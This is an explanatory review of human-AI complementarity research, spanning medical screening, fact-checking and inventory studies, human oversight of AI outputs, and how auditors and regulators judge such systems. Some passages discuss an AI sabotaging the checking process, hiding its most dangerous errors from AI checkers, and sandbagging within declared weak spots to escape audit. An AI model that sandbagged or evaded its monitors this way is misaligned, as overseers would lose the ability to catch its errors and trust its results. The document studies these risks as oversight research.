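None of the explanations the researchers tried did significantly better than showing the AI's confidence, whether they highlighted the words that supported the AI's answer, highlighted the evidence for both answers, or were written by a person. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. Participants got feedback on every item, so the experiments are also evidence against the idea that explanations plus feedback are enough.

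Another version also gave arguments for the other answer when the AI was unsure. People then followed the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not improve. Doubting the AI could help only if they got the answer right themselves.

Bansal and colleagues attribute the small gain on book reviews to overlap between the AI's errors and people's. On beer reviews and logic questions, the AI was right on many items that people found hard, but on book reviews it rarely was. They conclude that equal accuracy isn't enough to make a person and an AI work well together, and that developers could train an AI directly to complement people.

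The finding fits the theory, but the evidence is weak. The AI made only eight errors on the 50 book reviews. The paper attributes the small gain to errors that the AI shared with people, but also says that most people were right about most of the reviews the AI got wrong. Participants also reported ignoring the AI more often on book reviews than on the other tasks, which could by itself explain the small gain.

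Another test uses the data that Vodrahalli and colleagues collected for their study of exaggerated confidence. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) estimates how much someone could improve on people's own answers by making perfect use of the AI's confidence ratings. Across four tasks, this estimate predicted how much people actually improved with the AI's advice. Four tasks are too few to establish a rule, and the improvement is measured only against people working alone, but the result suggests that people pick up some of the information they lack.

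### Anchoring and automation bias

When people follow wrong advice, researchers usually blame automation bias or anchoring. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. Anchoring is the influence of the first answer people see on their later judgment, whether or not it came from a machine. For example, a radiologist who sees "benign" before looking at a scan may look mainly for signs that the tumour is benign. *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices* (2023) found anchoring among people who searched through complicated options with an AI helper, and the strength of the bias predicted how well they chose.

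*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) gives results for each of 15 cases in which people had to tell cancer from benign growths. The figures below are averages over those cases.

| | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 cases the AI got right | 52% | 100% | 77% |
| 3 cases the AI got wrong | 57% | 0% | 27% |
| All 15 cases | 53% | 80% | 67% |

The AI's advice helped overall, but where the AI was wrong, people who received its advice gave only about half as many right answers as they would have without it. For example, 86% of people recognised one cancer unaided, but only 46% did so with the AI, which was wrong with 94% confidence. People also rejected a lot of good advice. If they had kept all their own right answers and adopted all of the AI's right answers, they would have averaged about 91%.

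Automation bias does more harm with an AI trained to complement people than with an accurate one. Of the two earlier models, A is more accurate, while B shares few of the person's errors. With a careful person who settles 80% of disagreements correctly, the team gets 886 of 1,000 cases right with A and 918 with B. If, in half of the disagreements, the same person accepts the AI's answer without thinking, the total with A rises to 893, because A is nearly always right when the two disagree. The total with B falls to 884, below the 900 that A gets right alone. A developer who trains an AI like B relies on people to stay alert.

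Bansal and colleagues suggest showing the AI's answer only after people have given their own. In their logic task, the AI's answer appeared in a separate panel, and participants more often used it to check an answer they had already reached. But people can become attached to their first answer. The knee radiologists described earlier answered first, mostly kept their answers, and did worse than the AI alone. Having people answer first also means the AI saves them no time.

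### Teams that did well

Some of the best medical results come from deferral, where the person never sees the AI's answer and so cannot be anchored by it. Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) built a system that uses an AI's score to decide whether to accept the AI's reading of a medical image or the clinicians'. On past British mammograms, it raised 25% fewer false alarms than two radiologists with an arbiter, without missing more cancers. For tuberculosis, it did better than both the clinicians and the AI alone with three of the five commercial AIs tested. The AIs were finished products, so these gains came from combining them with clinicians after training. The study also used recorded readings, and radiologists may read differently when they receive only the cases an AI passes on.

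The largest trial with live decisions took place in Sweden and randomly assigned about 106,000 women to cancer screening with or without AI. Gommers and colleagues reported the results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. This is good evidence that AI improves screening, but no group had its scans read by the AI alone, so the trial does not show that the radiologists improved on the AI.

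*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) did include a test of the AI alone. In its classroom game, 69 participants decided how much stock to order for a shop over many periods. A standard formula suggested an order based on past demand, and a language model could then adjust it using other clues, such as the season or a late delivery. Each participant played under three arrangements, in random order. The researchers also ran the formula and the language model without people. Higher scores mean more profit.

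| Who decided | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Language model, using the formula | 0.482 |
| Person, advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| Person, advised by the language model and the formula | 0.534 |
| Language model, with guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |

People advised by the language model scored about 10% more than the better of two baselines, the language model alone and people with only the formula. People in the second baseline already had a computer's advice, so they weren't working entirely alone. When the same participants could guide the language model only occasionally, they did no better than the model alone. The gain therefore depended on how the team divided the work as well as on who was in it.

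Baek and colleagues found that people helped most where the language model had overlooked something. In one of the three games, some orders never arrived, but the formula went on counting them as stock in transit. The language model did not always notice this, but participants often did and ordered more. They used the same kind of reasoning as the language model, but didn't make all the same mistakes. Nobody had trained the model to leave these errors for people to correct, and a stronger model might not make them.

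Average scores could also rise without any real teamwork, if weak players copied the AI and strong players ignored it. To test this, the researchers compared the distribution of scores with and without the language model. Suppose 80% of people could reach a score of at most 0.5 by choosing the better of their own play and the AI's, but only 40% of those who work with the AI score 0.5 or less. Then at least 40% of people must have done better working with the AI than they or the AI could have done alone. By this method, at least 30% to 60% of participants gained, depending on the game, but others lost. Compared with the better of their own play and the AI's, the average gain per person was clearly positive in only one game and slightly negative in another.

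### Testing an AI designed for the team

None of these results directly compares the two ways of training an AI. Mahmood, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance*, made that comparison with real people. They started from evidence that people accept advice mainly when they are unsure of their own answer. In their model, a person keeps an answer held with confidence above some threshold and otherwise adopts the AI's. If *F*(*C*) is the probability that the threshold lies below the person's confidence *C*, the team's expected loss on a case is

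*F*(*C*) × (person's loss) + (1 − *F*(*C*)) × (AI's loss).

Training cannot change the first term, so each training case should have a weight of 1 − *F*(*C*). If every threshold is equally likely, this weight becomes 1 − *C*, which Amin and colleagues later used for their correcting model.

The researchers first simulated admissions officers who were 90% accurate on one group of applicants and 60% accurate on another. Weighted training improved the team's accuracy under all five threshold patterns they tried. Weights based on a wrong guess about the thresholds usually helped too, except when people's thresholds tended to be either very low or very high. The advantage over ordinary training was largest when the ordinary AI was good at the same cases as the person, as the theory of overlapping errors predicts.

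Researchers randomly assigned real participants to work with an AI trained to cover human errors or one trained to maximise its own accuracy. Teams whose AI was trained to cover human errors were significantly more accurate, and most of the gain came from cases in which people were less confident. This is the most direct evidence that training an AI for the team's accuracy can work outside a simulation. However, the experiment compared teams with each other, and the better team may still be less accurate than an AI alone.

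McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, also made that comparison in a preregistered hiring game. Participants saw which role each of 25 imaginary applicants wanted, and an algorithm used only the applicant's personality type. All the engineering applicants were good hires, but only some of the sales and communications applicants were. Either piece of information alone was enough to get 76% of decisions right.

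One version of the algorithm gave the advice that would be right most often if people always followed it. Another gave the best advice for applicants who weren't engineers, on the assumption that participants would hire engineers regardless. The two versions differed on only one personality type. Suppose five applicants have that type, and the two engineers among them are good hires but only one of the other three is. The advice "hire" is right for three of the five and "don't hire" for only two, so the first version advises "hire". But a participant who always hires engineers and otherwise follows the advice makes three correct decisions with "hire" and four with "don't hire". The second version therefore advises "don't hire", even though that advice is less accurate on its own.

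Participants behaved much as this reasoning assumes. They did better with advice designed to complement what they knew than with the advice that was most accurate on its own. With the best design, they also beat both unaided participants and the best algorithm alone. The game made this easier than most jobs would. McLaughlin and Spiess derived the rules from a known set of applicants instead of training an AI on data. Participants could also look up how role and personality determined who was good and what the algorithm advised for each type, so they knew exactly when to ignore it.

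Similar training has helped in tasks where people and AI must coordinate their actions. In an experiment with 300 online workers, *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (2024) paired people with AI partners in a game that paid only if both players reached the same goal. An AI trained with a model of human behaviour did better than one trained only with copies of itself, and an AI that also accounted for what people believed about its intentions did better still. However, the players had to anticipate each other's moves rather than decide which of two answers was right.

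## Whether human judgment still adds to the oversight of AI outputs

AI developers face a similar choice when they check their models' outputs. People rate a model's answers during training, read its conversations for signs of deception and test whether it will follow dangerous instructions. Their mistakes can last, because if raters reward answers that only look right, the model learns to produce more of them.

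Many companies therefore use AI to check AI. Bloomberg's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026) notes that this is faster and that studies suggest AI can outperform people at finding weaknesses in models. But Xu and colleagues warn that an AI overseer may share blind spots with the model it checks.

A human checker needs an assistant that finds the flaws they miss, even if another assistant would find more flaws overall. An assistant built from the model being checked may be poor at this, because whatever led the model to produce a flaw can also lead the assistant to miss it. Training the model on human ratings adds to the problem, because it tends to remove only the flaws that people notice.

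*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "amplified oversight" for attempts to use AI to extend people's ability to supervise AI systems, even those that outperform people in some domains. This is also called scalable oversight, although that term can also mean just checking a very large number of outputs.

### Showing people the evidence or the verdict

Jain and colleagues, most of them then at Google DeepMind, studied fact-checking using 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot had given to users. Trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on human demonstrations. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most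 common verdict, and measured the AI's confidence as the share of valid runs that gave that verdict.

They also recruited 475 people online who were not fact-checking specialists. Individually, these participants were right 75.1% of the time. The table shows what happened when their majority verdict replaced the AI's on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower.

| Who decided | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 low-confidence sentences |
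|---|---|---|
| People | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| AI, with people deciding the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| AI, with people deciding the 280 after seeing its evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

Deferral therefore achieved complementarity, even though the AI was much more accurate than the people overall. The gain from unaided people was about 30 sentences. This may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result.

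They then gave nine groups of people a different kind of help each and compared them with a tenth group that had none. These are individual people's results on the 280 sentences for three of the groups. The last figure is an estimate from the others in its row.

| What people saw | All 280 | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
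| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

People who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning did best when the AI was right and worst when it was wrong, so this help improved their overall accuracy little. Showing the AI's confidence as well did not solve the problem, even though its confidence on these sentences was low, and paying people a bonus for accuracy did not solve it either. Search results and quotations were the only help that clearly raised overall accuracy. When the AI's verdict was wrong, people who received them did no worse than unaided people.

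Jain and colleagues suggest that a quotation can be accurate and useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. Someone who sees only the quotation also has to reach their own conclusion. The AI was wrong on about 40% of these sentences, so its conclusions were the least reliable part of its output. In another version, people saw one case for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate". They were right only 64.9% of the time, and may have ignored the long text.

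Some of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% probably came from practice, because the later experiment was open to people who had taken part in earlier ones. In a further round, individuals without help were right 82.7% of the time on the full set. Deferring to a majority of these practised people gave 90.3% accuracy when they had no help and 90.5% when they saw the AI's evidence. Deferral still beat the AI alone, but the benefit of showing evidence had almost disappeared. On the 280 difficult sentences, showing people everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, lowered individual accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%.

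### A wider range of questions

Fact-checking may suit this approach unusually well, because the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy and people could search the web. Xu and colleagues tested the approach on their more varied questions, where people could have corrected GPT-5-mini on at most 8.9% of the questions. The best deferral rule raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a gain of about four questions out of 952, which the study was much too small to distinguish from chance.

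The rules sent only about 1–7% of the questions to people. They depended on confidence, but on questions about deception the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Yet human and AI errors differed most on these questions. In one set of conversations, for example, people recognised attempts at social manipulation, while the model was better at spotting technical threats.

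Xu and colleagues also tested two kinds of help on questions where the model was unsure. One showed people the model's two likeliest answers with short explanations. On 122 test questions, this help raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. But accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and by only 5.3 where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. People mostly adopted the model's right answers instead of learning to correct its wrong ones.

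The other method split each question into subtasks and gave people the ones where the model's confidence was low. It helped with some factual questions and long texts but failed on deception. Given a conversation about gardening, the model produced subtasks about the gardening advice and none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

### Safety tasks and the effect of help

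Jain later left Google DeepMind and helped found Sampura Research, a non-profit that studies how people and AI can oversee AI together. In October 2026, its researchers and others published the largest test so far in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, whose first authors are Sander Lanbo Shi and Miranda Anna Christ. In the test, 416 people recruited online made 35,613 judgments about 3,957 questions from eight data sets. Some questions ask whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, whether an AI agent's message is deceptive, or which of two replies a user preferred. Others test cultural knowledge, reasoning or facts.

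Three people answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the committee's. Committees were right on 62.5% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, on 65.3%. Only the committee was right on 12.7%, and only Sonnet on 15.5%. A team that always chose the right answer when either had it would therefore score 78.0%, the oracle ceiling. To beat Sonnet alone, the team would have to choose correctly on more than 55% of the questions that only one of them got right. With Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a Google model, in place of Sonnet, only the committee was right on 13.2% of the questions, and the ceiling was 76.6%.

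These figures come from tasks that Shi and colleagues chose to leave room for improvement, so the figures don't measure how much people would add to oversight in general. A task qualified only if a screening model was right less than 70% of the time. Several tests were rejected because AI already did too well on them, including one on detecting hidden backdoors in code, where accuracy was 95.8%.

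Both kinds of help were adapted from the earlier study. In one, Sonnet suggested three possible answers in random order, giving its reasons but not its confidence. In the other, Gemini split the question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was sure of and left the rest to the person. The table compares committees with the model that helped them. Its last column is calculated from the published shares and changes.

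| | All questions | Model wrong | Model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | 76% |
| Three answers suggested by Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% | 84% |
| No help, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | 78% |
| Subtasks prepared by Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% | 89% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but committees with help corrected far fewer of the model's errors. The share of cases in which a committee could correct the model fell from 12.7% to about 7% with Sonnet's suggestions and from 13.2% to about 8% with Gemini's subtasks. Even a perfect referee choosing between the committee and the model would then reach only about 72% accuracy with Sonnet and 71% with Gemini. Judged by overall accuracy, Gemini's help would count as an improvement, although it made people less useful as a check on Gemini.

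These comparisons are observational because the researchers collected the answers with and without help in separate studies and have no record of assigning people to them at random. The groups may therefore have differed in skill, but that alone would probably have moved accuracy in the same direction on both kinds of question, and it rose on one and fell on the other. Each method used only one model, so the results don't show which method is better. The models that gave help also had no web search, while the models that answered the factual and cultural questions did. This may partly explain why accuracy on the factual questions fell by 26.3 points with Sonnet's suggestions.

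In one case where the help misled people, an AI trading agent bought shares after an insider's tips and mentioned the tips in its report to its manager. The correct label was "not deceptive" because the report disclosed the tips, and all three people who worked without help chose it. Three others saw Sonnet's arguments for both labels, and all chose "deceptive", though with less confidence than the first group. This was typical of two of the data sets. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, people who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11% of the time on the deception questions and 16% on the questions about users' preferences.

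Subtasks could also lead people into errors that the model had not made. One question asked for a Danish film director whose birth year was a given number of years after those of two other people. Gemini's own answer was right, but people saw only its subtasks. Three people each started from a different fact that Gemini had filled in, and each reached a different wrong answer.

### Finding the corrections that people can make

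People working without help still offered many useful corrections, but the researchers could not reliably identify them. They tried 260 combinations of data set, confidence measure, calibration method and human-AI pairing. For each, they chose the deferral rule that did best on the test questions, which favours the rules. The average result was still 0.3 percentage points below that of the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

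That is a demanding benchmark, because a team may not know in advance which party will do better on a given data set. The best rule for Sonnet and unaided committees was right on 68.0% of the pooled test questions, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone. The gain is probably real, but the oracle ceiling was 79.1%, so the rule achieved only about a twelfth of the possible gain.

Sonnet's confidence was a particularly poor guide on safety questions. The researchers measured it partly by asking Sonnet each question five times. On unsafe tasks for the household robot, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times in 39 cases where the human committee was right. A rule that accepts the model's answer whenever all five attempts agree will never ask people about such cases. Across the household, deception and sabotage data sets, rules based on the model's consistency and rules based on the question's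 content all missed the same set of human corrections, about 59% of those available, compared with 3–4% on the other five data sets.

A team might do better if it knew which kinds of case people judge well. On household tasks with specific instructions, committees correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused two that the committees accepted. Among the safe tasks, Sonnet correctly accepted 15 that the committees refused, and the committees correctly accepted one that Sonnet refused. Always following the committee on these tasks would therefore have gained the team 49 right answers and lost it 17, compared with always following Sonnet. In a real setting, a missed danger may also be much worse than an unnecessary refusal.

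But the researchers found this pattern after seeing the answers, so it may not carry over to new tasks. They tested this by giving GPT-5.4-mini written rules for deciding who should answer each question, based on where people had done well in Xu and colleagues' study. Averaged over the eight data sets, the resulting team was about 1 point less accurate than GPT-5.4-mini alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

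They also trained a rule on joint data, as in the deferral methods described earlier. The rule used the internal activity of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, to predict whether the person or the model was more likely to be right. The resulting team beat both the person and the model working alone on two of the eight data sets, but not consistently.

In all three studies, the researchers kept the answering model fixed and combined its answers with people's. The disappointing results are therefore evidence against particular kinds of advice and ways of combining answers afterwards, not against training an AI to cover human errors. They do show that such training would be hard to use, because on several safety tasks nobody can yet reliably send people the cases they judge better than the AI.

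### A second AI as the partner

A developer could also pair the model with another AI, which is cheaper and faster than a person and often more accurate. Shi and colleagues compared both kinds of partner on the same questions. Sonnet's errors had a correlation of 0.60 with Gemini's, while each model's errors had a correlation of 0.41 with those of the human committees. Gemini could have raised Sonnet's accuracy from 67.0% to at most 74.9%, and the committees could have raised it to 79.1%. The committees were slightly less accurate than Gemini overall, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors on seven of the eight data sets.

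The 74.9% and 79.1% are upper limits, however, and the tested rules recovered little of the human advantage. The study also included only one pair of models, so it can't show that a second AI would always be worse than a committee.

Broader evidence suggests that other pairs have the same problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong give the same wrong answer. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The paper found substantially more agreement between models that were individually accurate, and between models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture. It concludes that models' errors are becoming more alike as the models improve.

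This measure excludes questions that either model gets right, so accurate models don't seem similar merely because both answer correctly. But it treats all wrong answers alike, even though some are closer to the truth. Better models may agree on those because they get further with the question, without sharing any deeper flaw. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses a different measure, which also counts agreement on right answers and takes the models' probabilities into account. As its title indicates, it also treats this similarity as a threat to oversight by AI.

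If models trained for accuracy converge in this way, replacing an AI checker with a more accurate one may improve oversight less than a developer would expect from its test scores. The developer could keep people involved, choose a checker from a different developer, or train a checker to find errors that other models miss. The last option applies complementary training to two AIs, and it would need joint data on both models' errors instead of data on a person's errors.

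### How long human strengths will last

Sampura's founders expect that, for many years, people will keep strengths that AI lacks. They want to build better "judges", meaning people, AI systems or both together, that assess whether an AI's behaviour is correct and aligned with human intentions. They acknowledge that many researchers expect the human role in oversight to shrink as AI matches or exceeds people on most tasks, and that much current research uses language models in place of human judges.

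The studies so far support parts of both views. People corrected errors made by two recent models, and did so on every data set in the October study. But the AI was more accurate overall in all three studies, and the researchers had to exclude tests on which AI made too few errors. The models were also not the strongest of their time. The rise in opportunity from 8.9% to 12.7% between the two later studies is not evidence of a trend, since the second used different questions and screened out tasks that were easy for AI.

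Better human judges might change the result. All three studies recruited ordinary people online, and Xu and colleagues point out that specialists could add much more on questions that require expert knowledge. The fact-checkers improved with practice, which also suggests that short experiments underestimate what people can contribute. Jain led or co-led all three studies, so other groups should try to repeat them, but the two later ones reported largely disappointing results for the approach he favours.

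Jain and colleagues argue that people will remain necessary even if AI becomes better at most checking, partly because human values keep changing and people are by definition the more accurate judges of what they prefer. A reader of a 2024 blog post on the subject by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues objected that people give different answers in different contexts and may reject their own answers on reflection, so a single response is not always the truth about what they want. The reader also expected AI to become good enough to predict people's judgments in new situations. Someone would still have to check those predictions, though, and the obvious standard would be people's considered judgments.

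Jain and colleagues also argue that a capable AI might sabotage the checking process. In that case, average accuracy is the wrong way to judge a human checker. An AI checker that is right 99% of the time is of little use if it hides the most dangerous 1%, while a less accurate person could still catch some of those cases. Two AI checkers might fail together if both had learned to deceive. But people can help in this way only if they form their own judgments, and the October results suggest that seeing an AI's suggested answers makes that less likely. Shi and colleagues therefore propose testing systems that show people evidence without a verdict, or that record a person's judgment before showing any advice.

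## How to test and audit an AI that is weaker on its own

A hospital that buys screening software, or a regulator that approves it, will usually ask how often the software is right on its own, which can lead them to favour a model that gives worse results when used with a radiologist. In the earlier example, model A alone gets 900 answers out of 1,000 right, and model B gets 850. But with a radiologist who settles 80% of the disagreements correctly, the team using B gets 918 right, against 886 for the team using A.

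A high standalone score, such as A's 90%, can also hide errors that the AI shares with its users. The radiologist and A agree on 880 cases and are both wrong on 90 of them (10%), while the radiologist and B agree on 690 and are both wrong on 20 (3%). A clinic has little reason to recheck a scan when the radiologist and the AI agree, so these errors tend to go unnoticed.

Even the standalone ranking depends on which cases the tester chooses. On the 200 cases that the radiologist gets wrong, A is right 55% of the time and B 90%. On the other 800, A is right 99% of the time and B 84%. If the cases the radiologist gets wrong made up half of the test set instead of a fifth, A would score 77% and B 87%. The two models tie when these cases make up 30% of the set. A developer could therefore make either model look better by choosing harder or easier cases.

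### When the person stops checking

Of B's 150 errors, 130 are on cases where the radiologist alone would be right. Training on the team's result is meant to put errors there, where the radiologist can catch them. If the radiologist is absent, or is tired and accepts every answer, nobody corrects those errors. The clinic then gets 85% of cases right with B and 90% with A.

In the seven clinical data sets that Campagner and colleagues analysed, when clinicians had been right and the AI was wrong, they switched to the AI's answer in 9% to 36% of cases, depending on the study. At those rates, the radiologist would accept between 12 and 47 of B's 130 errors, compared with between one and four of the 10 errors that A makes on such cases. These clinicians had recorded their own answers first, and the rates may be higher where people see the AI's answer before forming a view.

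The total for B's team drops below A's 900 only if an otherwise careful radiologist accepts B's answer without thinking on more than about 26% of cases.

A defender of B could reply that any adviser does harm when people stop checking it, and that a clinic could keep a more accurate model for the hours when no radiologist is available. The second model would cover planned absences, but it would help less when a radiologist is present and tired, because the clinic would first have to notice the tiredness.

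### What an auditor has to collect

An auditor can measure standalone accuracy with only the software and a set of cases with known answers. Checking B as a partner also requires joint data from the people who will use it. Ferrario and colleagues add that the auditor has to record the interaction, including the procedure for consulting the AI, any answers that people revise and the final decision.

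Such an audit also needs more cases than a simple accuracy test, because only the disagreements show how well a team settles them. Testing B on 1,000 cases would produce about 310 disagreements. If the radiologist settled 80% of them correctly, the margin of error would be 4 to 5 percentage points either way. B's team needs to settle 74% correctly to beat A alone, so 1,000 cases would be barely enough to tell whether it does. Testing one radiologist on 200 cases would not be enough, because the margin would be about 10 points.

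This is harder in screening because cancers are rare. At the rate in the Dutch study described earlier, an auditor would need about 113,000 ordinary examinations to get 1,000 cancers.

The result also may not hold for other users. B loses its advantage if a new colleague's errors are unrelated to its own, and one person's errors can change over time. A's team score depends on its users too, so a hospital can't avoid this problem by choosing A. But A's standalone score remains a useful minimum whoever works with it, as long as the cases stay similar.

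### Telling intended weak spots from defects

Suppose an auditor finds that B misses many large, obvious tumours. The developer may have let B neglect them because radiologists nearly always see them, or the training data may have been faulty. A highly capable model might even underperform on purpose, which AI safety researchers call sandbagging. The auditor cannot tell which explanation is right from the number of errors alone. If B had been trained only for its own accuracy, the auditor could treat any such cluster of errors as a fault. Because B was trained to cover radiologists' errors instead, the developer has a ready excuse for its failures on easy cases.

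A weak spot makes sense only where people are strong, so joint data can show that some errors, such as B's 20 on cases that the radiologist also gets wrong, are not part of the plan. The developer could also state before the test which types of case the AI will handle badly, and how badly, so that the auditor can treat any other cluster of errors as a defect. However, this would not expose a model that sandbagged only within its declared weak spots, where an auditor expects failures and has the least reason to investigate them.

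### Responsibility and fairness

If B misses an obvious tumour and the radiologist accepts its answer, the developer can say that the radiologist was supposed to catch the error, and the radiologist can reply that the hospital bought the software to prevent such errors. This dispute can arise with any AI adviser, but B's developer chose to leave easy tumours to the radiologist. It is fair to expect the radiologist to catch them only if the developer disclosed that choice.

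With deferral, a log can show whether the software or the radiologist decided each case. But a radiologist who never saw a scan could not have caught the error on it, so more of the responsibility falls on whoever designed and approved the hand-over rule. Ferrario and colleagues want organisations to assign responsibility and set procedures for handling disagreements before they deploy a system. That makes it clear who has to answer for an error, but it doesn't settle whether responsibility is divided fairly.

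Overall accuracy can also rise while one group of patients receives worse diagnoses than an unaided doctor would give, as in Donahue and colleagues' example.

A deferral rule affects how work, delays and errors are distributed. If a rule sends most scans of dense breast tissue to radiologists, women with dense breasts may wait longer for their results, and the radiologists will spend more of the day on difficult images. But an auditor can inspect a written rule more easily than a radiologist's habits. Madras and colleagues proposed learning to defer partly to make decisions fairer. To check whether a particular rule does this, auditors need the results for each group, because an overall score hides the differences between them.

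### What US regulators test

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already requires manufacturers to test some medical AI together with its users. If software marks possible breast cancers, lung nodules or tooth decay on medical images, the manufacturer must show that it improves the performance of the people reading those images. In its non-binding guidance *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the FDA recommends that several clinicians read a set of cases with and without the software. The clinicians and patients should be representative of the software's intended users and patients. If clinicians read the same cases in separate sessions, the FDA recommends a gap of at least four weeks so that they don't remember the cases.

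B's lower standalone score would not necessarily count against it in such a study, because B improves a careful radiologist's results more than A does. A is the safer choice for a manufacturer if the radiologist is poor at judging disagreements. A's team beats the unaided radiologist once it settles more than 8% of disagreements correctly, but B's team has to settle more than 42% correctly.

The standard comparison in these studies is with clinicians working without the software. For software that clinicians consult only after their own reading, the guidance also mentions comparing with double reading by two clinicians. Neither comparison shows whether the team is better than the AI alone. For example, the radiologist working with A would pass with 886, even though A alone gets 900.

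The guidance also lets manufacturers use a "stress test", which contains more cases that clinicians find difficult than ordinary practice does. This could favour an AI trained to cover human errors. The FDA warns that a stress test can bias the results, and it advises against selecting cases according to how well the software performs. But selecting cases that clinicians find difficult would also tend to select cases that B handles well, because its training aims to make it strong where clinicians struggle. The test would include few of the cases that B neglects.

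The rules also require enough cases from important subsets, such as patients with other diseases or images from different equipment, to estimate performance in each. This could reveal some of B's weak spots, but only ones that match the chosen subsets. The guidance doesn't expect statistically significant results for each subset unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about that subset.

The FDA's companion guidance, *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data*, treats standalone performance as a separate part of an application. According to a summary by Innolitics, a medical-software company, the algorithm in one dental X-ray product found 66.4% of the individual abnormalities on its own, and readers found 16.2 percentage points more of them with its help than without it. These figures don't show whether the readers tended to find the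 abnormalities that the algorithm missed. The manufacturer could probably work this out, because such a study records unaided readings of images that the software also analyses.

In April 2026, the FDA refused a request from Harrison.ai to exempt certain radiology software from review before sale. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the company argued radiologists would readily notice changes that affected safety. The FDA replied that the true diagnosis is often unknown until after an error has done harm. With a screening mammogram, a doctor often cannot tell a correct alarm from a false one without a biopsy. By the same reasoning, radiologists might not notice if B's intended weak spots grew after an update.

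### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act has separate requirements for accuracy and human oversight in systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Article 15(3) requires the instructions for use to declare the systems' accuracy levels and the relevant metrics.

Neither provision sets a minimum percentage. B's developer could argue that 85% is appropriate for software that always works with a radiologist, and could declare the team's accuracy as an additional measure. But the text refers to the accuracy of the AI system, so a regulator might not accept a good team score as a substitute. The European Commission must also encourage benchmarks for measuring accuracy. If those benchmarks test only the AI, A will score higher than B.

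A radiologist would also learn too little from a declared accuracy of 85%. B is right on 90% of the cases that the radiologist gets wrong and 84% of the rest. To use B safely, the radiologist needs to know which kinds of scan it misreads.

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 14(4), overseers must be able to watch for anomalies and remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe this as an attempt to "de-bias" human oversight. But awareness is hard to connect to results. A hospital could train all its radiologists to recognise automation bias and still not know whether they accept 9% or 36% of the errors they should catch. That difference matters more for B than for A, because B's design depends on people catching its errors.

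These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. Articles 14 and 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as judging whether people are creditworthy. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

These duties will generally not apply to high-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Retraining an older model to cover its users' errors might count as such a change. Developers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even without such a change.

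### Judging the whole decision process

Ferrario and colleagues offer a philosophical reason to judge the team instead of the AI alone. They start from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually gives true results. When a radiologist uses an AI, the relevant process includes both of them and the procedure they follow. A patient can reasonably accept the diagnosis if that process is reliable, even if the AI alone is not.

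Ferrario and colleagues treat past complementarity as evidence that the process is reliable. But a process can be reliable without it, since a person who always follows a perfect AI is reliable but can't outperform it. Two poor judges can also do better together than either does alone and still be unreliable. Ferrario and colleagues therefore want other evidence too, such as results for subgroups, tests under realistic conditions, training for users and monitoring after release.

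One of their examples is a mathematics student who uses an error-prone chatbot but checks its work against textbooks and lecture notes. His record of catching its errors gives a classmate some reason to accept the results, but a weak one, because nobody has tested the chatbot for this task and no institution supervises its use. By the same standard, B could still be acceptable despite its low standalone score, but relying on it widely would require more evidence than one successful trial with a few radiologists.

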